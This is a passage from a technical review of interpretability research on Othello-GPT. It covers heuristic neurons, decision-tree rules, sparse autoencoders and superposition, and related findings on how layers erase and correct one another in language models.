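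Lin and colleagues then ablated the pattern neurons. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average and raised that of other squares by 0.03%, a small effect in the expected direction. In layer 7, ablation raised the move's probability by 15%, so those neurons suppress legal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that they even out the predictions. Moves in the training games are sampled uniformly from the legal moves, so a move that is legal along three lines should get no more probability than a move that is legal along one.

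Some neurons, called "clock neurons", fire at particular stages of the game and barely respond to the board. The move number alone helps predict which moves are legal, since corners and edges are rarely playable early on.

### Is it just a bag of heuristics?

Lin and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT probably computes the board with many rules, each of which applies to a small part of the board and is often but not always right. They could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside these rules. The name "bag of heuristics" makes this sound like a failure to learn Othello properly, and some commenters on the post discussed whether a transformer could do any better.

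One commenter argued that the model may not have enough layers to update the board move by move. If the board after move 20 is finished only after layer 5, the model can update it for move 21 in layer 6 at the earliest and for move 22 in layer 7, which leaves no layer for move 23. At each move, the model has to work with earlier boards that are only partly computed, so applying rules that are usually right and then correcting the errors may be close to the best available method. The commenter also doubted that general rules would save much, because the model would still have to apply them separately at every place on the board.

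Another commenter questioned whether "heuristics or algorithm" is a clear distinction for a parallel computer. A fast circuit for adding numbers also looks like a mass of unrelated local checks, although a short description generates all of them. On this view, the important question is whether Othello-GPT's rules form a regular family. The move detectors clearly do, with one for each playable square, and the pattern neurons nearly do. No one has catalogued the rules that decide who owns a disc, and the rule in neuron L1N421 does not carry over to other parts of the board.

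### Decision trees and a failed theory of flips

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how much of the model consists of readable rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues trained a decision tree for every neuron to predict its activation from the true state of the board, the last move and the squares it flipped. Each prediction depends on at most four yes/no tests, so each path to a high activation translates into a rule such as "C0 is blank and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" (their example is Nanda's diagonal). In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

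To test whether the rules matter, they chose two patterns for each playable square, one diagonal and one along a row or column, that each make the same move legal. They ablated the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then compared positions that contained only this pattern with positions that contained only the other, as a control. The results were clearest for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block:

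| Effect of the ablation on the legal move | Matched pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |

The neurons contribute to the moves their rules describe. But in about two thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the model must have other ways to find it. Other neurons that use the same board are a more likely source than a second copy of the board. A second copy is unlikely because when Singh and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the stream after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance.

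A rule for when a neuron fires also doesn't show what the neuron does. Of the four neurons whose trees best matched "G2 has just flipped", two wrote "G2 is theirs" and the other two did something else.

The other study, Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, asked how the model gets the board in the first place. For discs already on the board, the problem has a simple form. Let *b* be +1 for mine and −1 for theirs, and let *c* be 1 if the last move captured the disc and 0 otherwise. Then

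$$b_t = -b_{t-1} - 2c_t$$

The term $b_{t-1}$ has a minus sign because "mine" and "theirs" swap at every move. Nanda had guessed at a similar division of work, with MLPs computing captures and attention adding them up. If so, a head that mixed the two players' moves would partly cancel its own signal because of the swap. This would explain Maar's finding that most attention heads attend mainly to one player's moves.

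Captures have proved harder to explain. Maar proposed a theory of how the MLP layers compute which discs flip, then disproved it. He took this as mild evidence against the view that individual neurons carry out readable rules, but noted that he had tested only one very specific set of rules.

Differences between layers explain most of the disagreement. Singh and colleagues' readable neurons cluster in layers 5 and 6, where the model uses a board representation that is nearly complete, and removing them from those layers harmed the model's predictions most. Lin and colleagues also found few pattern neurons in layers 0 to 2. Maar was trying to explain how the model computes flips, which happens mostly in earlier layers.

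But L1N421 and the move detectors are early neurons with readable rules. A poor tree score in an early layer also doesn't prove that a neuron has no rule, because the trees are given the true current board, while an early neuron has only the moves and a partly computed board. A capture that depends on the order of several earlier moves would be hard to express in four questions about the current position. So the evidence for readable rules is strong where the model uses the board, but patchy where it computes who owns each disc.

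### How close anyone has come to the whole model

Lin and colleagues had planned to rebuild Othello-GPT by hand from the rules they found, which would be the most convincing test of the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis, but no such rebuild seems to have appeared. Singh and colleagues came closest by taking whole layers and replacing each neuron that their decision trees predicted well with its tree. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas deleting the same neurons, or fixing them at their average activations, sharply reduced its accuracy. But they left out layer 7 and kept the original attention heads, along with every neuron that the trees did not predict well, including more than half of layer 5.

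A UCLA thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced entire MLP layers in a 6×6 model with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce a layer's output using only a few active features at a time. Accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%, compared with 99.62% for the original model. With this approach, researchers don't have to explain every neuron, but they still have to work out what the learned features mean.

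## Automatic feature finding and experiments on language models

A linear probe can only find properties that someone has labelled in advance. Researchers looking for features nobody has thought of mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a list of directions from the activations alone. SAEs are mainly meant to undo superposition, so they are also the obvious tool for Nanda's question of whether Othello-GPT stores more features than its 512 dimensions can keep separate.

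Nanda guessed that Othello-GPT uses superposition, meaning that it represents more features than it has dimensions, partly because the board alone takes up about a quarter of the dimensions. Neuron L5N1393 detects one particular line of three squares, and if the model tracks many such lines, the number of features grows quickly. Othello features are also mostly yes-or-no facts, which can share dimensions more easily than graded ones because a little interference doesn't turn a "no" into a "yes".

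### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In the standard version, which Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, an encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds the features back together:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

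Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, with length 1, and the matching entry of *f* is that feature's strength. The list is longer than the vector, for instance 8,192 features for a stream of 512 numbers. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The training data has no labels for squares or discs.

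Nobody has a full list of the features an SAE ought to find in a language model. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, such as how few features are active at once, how well the model performs when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction, and how easily a person or another model can interpret the features. An SAE could do well on all of these and still miss something important. Othello-GPT offers a better test because linear probes have already shown that its activations represent the board.

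### Every type of feature, or nine out of 180

Early results seemed to conflict. Zhengfu He and colleagues trained a separate dictionary, much like an SAE, on the output of each attention and MLP layer in their small six-layer model. They found features for the current move in the early layers, for discs on particular squares in the middle layers, and for blank squares and legal moves in the last layer. They concluded that dictionary learning had found every type of feature known from probing, but they didn't count how many squares the features covered.

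Robert Huben and colleagues measured how well SAE features matched the board state in an eight-layer model they had trained. They scored each of the SAE's 1,024 features by AUROC, the probability that the feature is more active in a random position with a given property than in a random position without it, where 0.5 is chance. Linear probes scored above 0.9 on 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state. SAE features scored above 0.9 on only nine, all of which were for whether a square was blank. Using separate weights for the encoder and decoder and trying earlier layers raised the count to 33.

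Their model predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time, far more often than the original did. This higher error rate probably doesn't explain the result, because a group in Nanda's training programme got very similar results from the original weights.

Both findings can be true, because a few good features are enough to show that a type exists, while Huben and colleagues required a separate, accurate feature for every square and state. They also looked for features in the residual stream, which combines everything the model has computed so far, rather than in each layer's output separately.

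The sparsity penalty is another likely reason. Suppose "C2 is mine" and "C3 is mine" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are true. Two separate features reconstruct their sum with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. For *n* squares the penalties are *n* and √*n*, so training favours features for groups of discs that often occur together. For example, Huben and colleagues found a feature that was active when five particular squares in a line all held white discs. This feature doesn't work as a detector for any one of the five squares, because it is inactive whenever one of the others differs.

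To separate these possibilities, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on the original Othello-GPT's residual stream after the sixth layer and scored them in two ways. Coverage is the average F1 score of the single best feature for each square and colour. For board reconstruction, they labelled each feature with every property that holds at least 95% of the time when the feature is active, then rebuilt the board from the combined labels of all the active features.

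| Best result on Othello | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Nearly all of the board can be recovered from the features, but the information is often spread over several of them. When a feature for five discs in a line is active, it provides a lot of information about the board, which helps reconstruction but adds little to coverage.

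The gap in coverage between the SAE (0.52) and the probe (0.99) may be smaller than it looks. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) note in *From States to Dynamics* that the scoring code leaves out the 64 properties for blank squares but still divides by all 192, so no SAE can score above 0.667. If the published 0.52 was calculated this way, the SAE's average over the 128 properties it was scored on is about 0.78. The probe's 0.99 is above the limit, so it can't have been calculated this way, and the two figures may not be on the same scale.

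*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is more favourable to SAEs, arguing that they give a more robust picture of features made from several parts, while probes mostly find whatever helps with classification. Probes are clearly better for a property that researchers can label, such as the colour of a disc, but SAEs can find features that nobody would have thought to train a probe for, such as those five discs in a line.

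### Tracing circuits between learned features

He and colleagues mainly wanted the features in order to trace circuits. For fixed attention weights, attention only moves and adds vectors, so a feature's strength splits into contributions from features in earlier layers. An MLP is harder because its neurons are non-linear. Their activation function has the form *z*·σ(*z*), where σ acts as a gate, and He and colleagues hold the gate at its current value. The contribution of an earlier feature with strength $c_k$ and direction $d_k$ to a later feature *Y* is then

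$$w_Y W_{out}\big[(W_{in}\, c_k d_k) \odot \sigma(W_{in}x)\big]$$

where $w_Y$ is the later feature's encoder row and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For 180 MLP features, they compared the five largest contributors found this way with the five found by removing one feature at a time. On average the shared features made up 68% of the two lists combined.

In one trace, He and colleagues examine how the model computes a capture, which researchers still understand poorly. White plays B4 and traps the black disc on C3 against D2. Three features from the first attention layer represent the last three moves, which lie on this line, and the next layer's MLP combines them like an AND gate into "C3 is mine". This is a clear account of one capture in one game, and they don't claim that the model computes captures this way in general.

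In another trace, the three largest contributors accounted for only a small part of a feature's strength, and most of the other contributors had nearly the same meaning. He and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the model, although they had trained it without dropout. This is some evidence that dropout does not cause all of Othello-GPT's redundancy, but the dictionary may also have split one direction into several near-copies.

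Their tracing also treats LayerNorm as linear. This is reasonable for a single input, because the scale factor is just a number, but it leaves open Nanda's question of whether the model uses differences in that number between positions.

Tracing is useful only if people can understand the features it connects. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhiyuan Zhang tested this on the 6×6 model by fitting a decision tree to predict each SAE feature from about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game.

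| SAE features whose best rule has | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 above 0.99 (%) | 35.8 | 28.2 | 20.7 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| F1 above 0.90 (%) | 50.2 | 61.1 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 43.3 |

Zhang emphasises the first row and concludes that features become harder to interpret with depth, but the second row shows no steady decline. Some early features represent a simple, exact fact, such as that nobody has yet played on a certain square, so a rule can match them perfectly. Later features more often have rules that are nearly right. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the readable neurons that Singh and colleagues found late in the original model, since they also used a looser standard.

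### Detecting illegal moves

Cao and colleagues tried a more practical use of SAEs, detecting the original Othello-GPT's illegal moves from its activations without training on labelled examples. The model's top prediction is almost never illegal, but when they sampled 1,000 whole games from its probabilities, 11.5% contained an illegal move.

They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one and measured how far the residual stream $z_t$ moved at each step:

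$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2$$

After adjusting for the stage of the game, they compared the four steps starting at the replaced move with the four before it. Steps tended to become shorter after an illegal move. This detector had an AUROC of about 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It worked best for moves to empty squares that captured nothing, at about 0.76, and worst for moves to occupied squares, at about 0.60.

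They then measured the same distance between lists of SAE feature strengths, using eight types of SAE with similar sparsity. The gated SAE, which determines whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, did best, raising the AUROC to about 0.75. Some of the other types also improved on the raw stream.

The gain is modest. A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached 0.94, so the residual stream contains much more information about legality than either version of the detector uses. Because the distance combines all 8,192 features, the improvement doesn't show that any single feature represents "illegal move".

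### Whether Othello-GPT uses superposition

None of these results shows that Othello-GPT uses superposition. An SAE has more features than the stream has dimensions because researchers build it that way. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) reports that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The random-weights row in Karvonen and colleagues' table doesn't rule this out, because it comes from a fully trained SAE on a model with random weights.

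Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. If two neurons have activations *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are features, each neuron responds to both features, but the features have perpendicular directions and don't interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the features, requiring that their directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated kind still recover each one to a stated accuracy.

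Superposition works best for features that are rarely active, because two rare features seldom interfere. In the survey's simplest example, two features share one dimension. As they become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while a linear decoder always leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

By this standard the board is a poor candidate. In an average position about half the squares hold a disc, so the board's features are active all the time, and 124 directions for the squares would fit into 512 dimensions without overlapping. Lee and colleagues found overlap between the square vectors, which suggests some sharing, but this could be because neighbouring squares are related and not because the model has too few dimensions.

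The lines that make moves legal are a better candidate, because there are 960 of them and each is rare. But the neurons that detect these lines may signal only that a certain square is legal, and there are just 60 such signals. Nobody seems to have counted the separate features in the residual stream.

### Erasing and correcting in language models

Several of Nanda's broader questions concern transformers in general, and researchers have made more progress on some of them in language models. One is whether a model erases information it no longer needs. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found an example of this in a four-layer language model that Nanda had trained on web text and code. The model's residual stream has 512 dimensions, the same as Othello-GPT's.

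They tracked how much of a component's output *b* was still present in the stream *a* at later layers:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

For one attention head in layer 0, this ratio stayed near 1 through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 90.7% of the early head's output. When the researchers hid that output from the values the six heads read, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to what the early head had written.

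The finding also exposes a weakness in a common way of measuring a component's effect, which is to project its output directly onto the model's predictions. By this measure, the early head in this model seemed to favour the correct next word in four chosen prompts, and it still seemed to when Janiak and colleagues gave it unrelated text. Later heads were cancelling much of its apparent effect. Nanda's way of splitting a probe reading into one term per component has the same weakness, because later components may cancel a large early term.

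In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found an effect that extends well beyond one head in one small model. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers partly oppose each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Two random vectors in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions would usually have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

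The pattern is absent at the start of training and grows over time. Strengthening one layer's contribution also makes the next layer correct it more. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the inappropriate ones. Clearing space is a less convincing explanation, because a model could do that at any later layer, and erasing information immediately leaves only one layer to use it.

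The readings for individual squares in Othello-GPT often rise and fall before they settle, which could come from a similar process. Nobody seems to have made the comparison between layers in that model. The result might well be negative, because Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT with dropout. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain why the two model families without the pattern, GPT-2 and Phi, lack it.

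### Backup heads

Nanda expected Othello-GPT to have backup heads. In language models, the way such components make up for an ablated one is known as self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use a small model to show why it is easy to confuse with erasure. An early component passes on its input *u* as *x*, and a later component adds *f* to it:

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

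If the later component is an eraser, *f* = −*x*, so the output is always 0. If it is a backup, *f* is 0 when *x* = *u* and becomes *u* when *x* is set to 0, so the output is always *u*. In both cases, ablating the early component does not change the output. Researchers can tell the two apart by looking at the later component during a normal run, when an eraser outputs −*x* and a perfect backup outputs 0. McGrath and colleagues found that these simple circuits described behaviour in real language models surprisingly well.

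Nanda went on to study the effect in language models, with Rushing, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024).

Self-repair also makes the ablations in Othello-GPT harder to interpret. When Singh and colleagues ablated the neurons for one line, the model still predicted some legal moves. Other neurons may have supported those moves all along, or they may have become more active after the ablation. Comparing the other neurons' activations with and without the ablation would show which happened.

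### Whether the toy model was a good bet

The language-model results weaken part of Nanda's case for Othello-GPT. He hoped it would provide existence proofs for phenomena such as memory management, but researchers found good examples in language models without its help. The four-layer language model is also small enough to study closely and has the advantage of being trained on text. Nanda himself had described tiny models trained exactly like large ones as good stand-ins. If Patrawala and colleagues are right about dropout, Othello-GPT could even have misled researchers about how modern language models correct themselves.

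The best argument for continuing with board games is that researchers already know the answers. Zhang makes this argument about sparse replacements for parts of a model. When a replacement fails in a large language model, the cause could be its design, too little training, or a representation that isn't sparse. The 6×6 model is small enough that researchers can train replacements that preserve almost all of its accuracy, which makes poor training a less likely explanation. The other problems remain, since a dictionary can preserve accuracy and still split or merge the model's features.

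Board games have also helped researchers compare ways of training SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries with 8,192 features captured the board better than dictionaries with 4,096, although the two scored equally on the usual measures. They also introduced a sparsity penalty that changes during training. With this penalty, standard SAEs reached about the same coverage as gated ones, which need 50% more computation per pass.

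Some researchers objected to Huben and colleagues' test, arguing that people don't get to choose a model's features. Perhaps the SAE found the features the model uses, and individual squares are the wrong standard for judging it. But edits along the probe directions change the model's moves as predicted, so the squares must be relevant to how it plays. Huben replied that an SAE might find many interpretable features in a more dangerous system and still miss the ones people need to know about.

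Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores work only for chess and Othello and depend on which features researchers choose to look for. A bad score on Othello therefore doesn't show that SAEs will miss important features in a language model. The reason for the bad score may still apply to language models, because the same penalty favors merging any features that often occur together.
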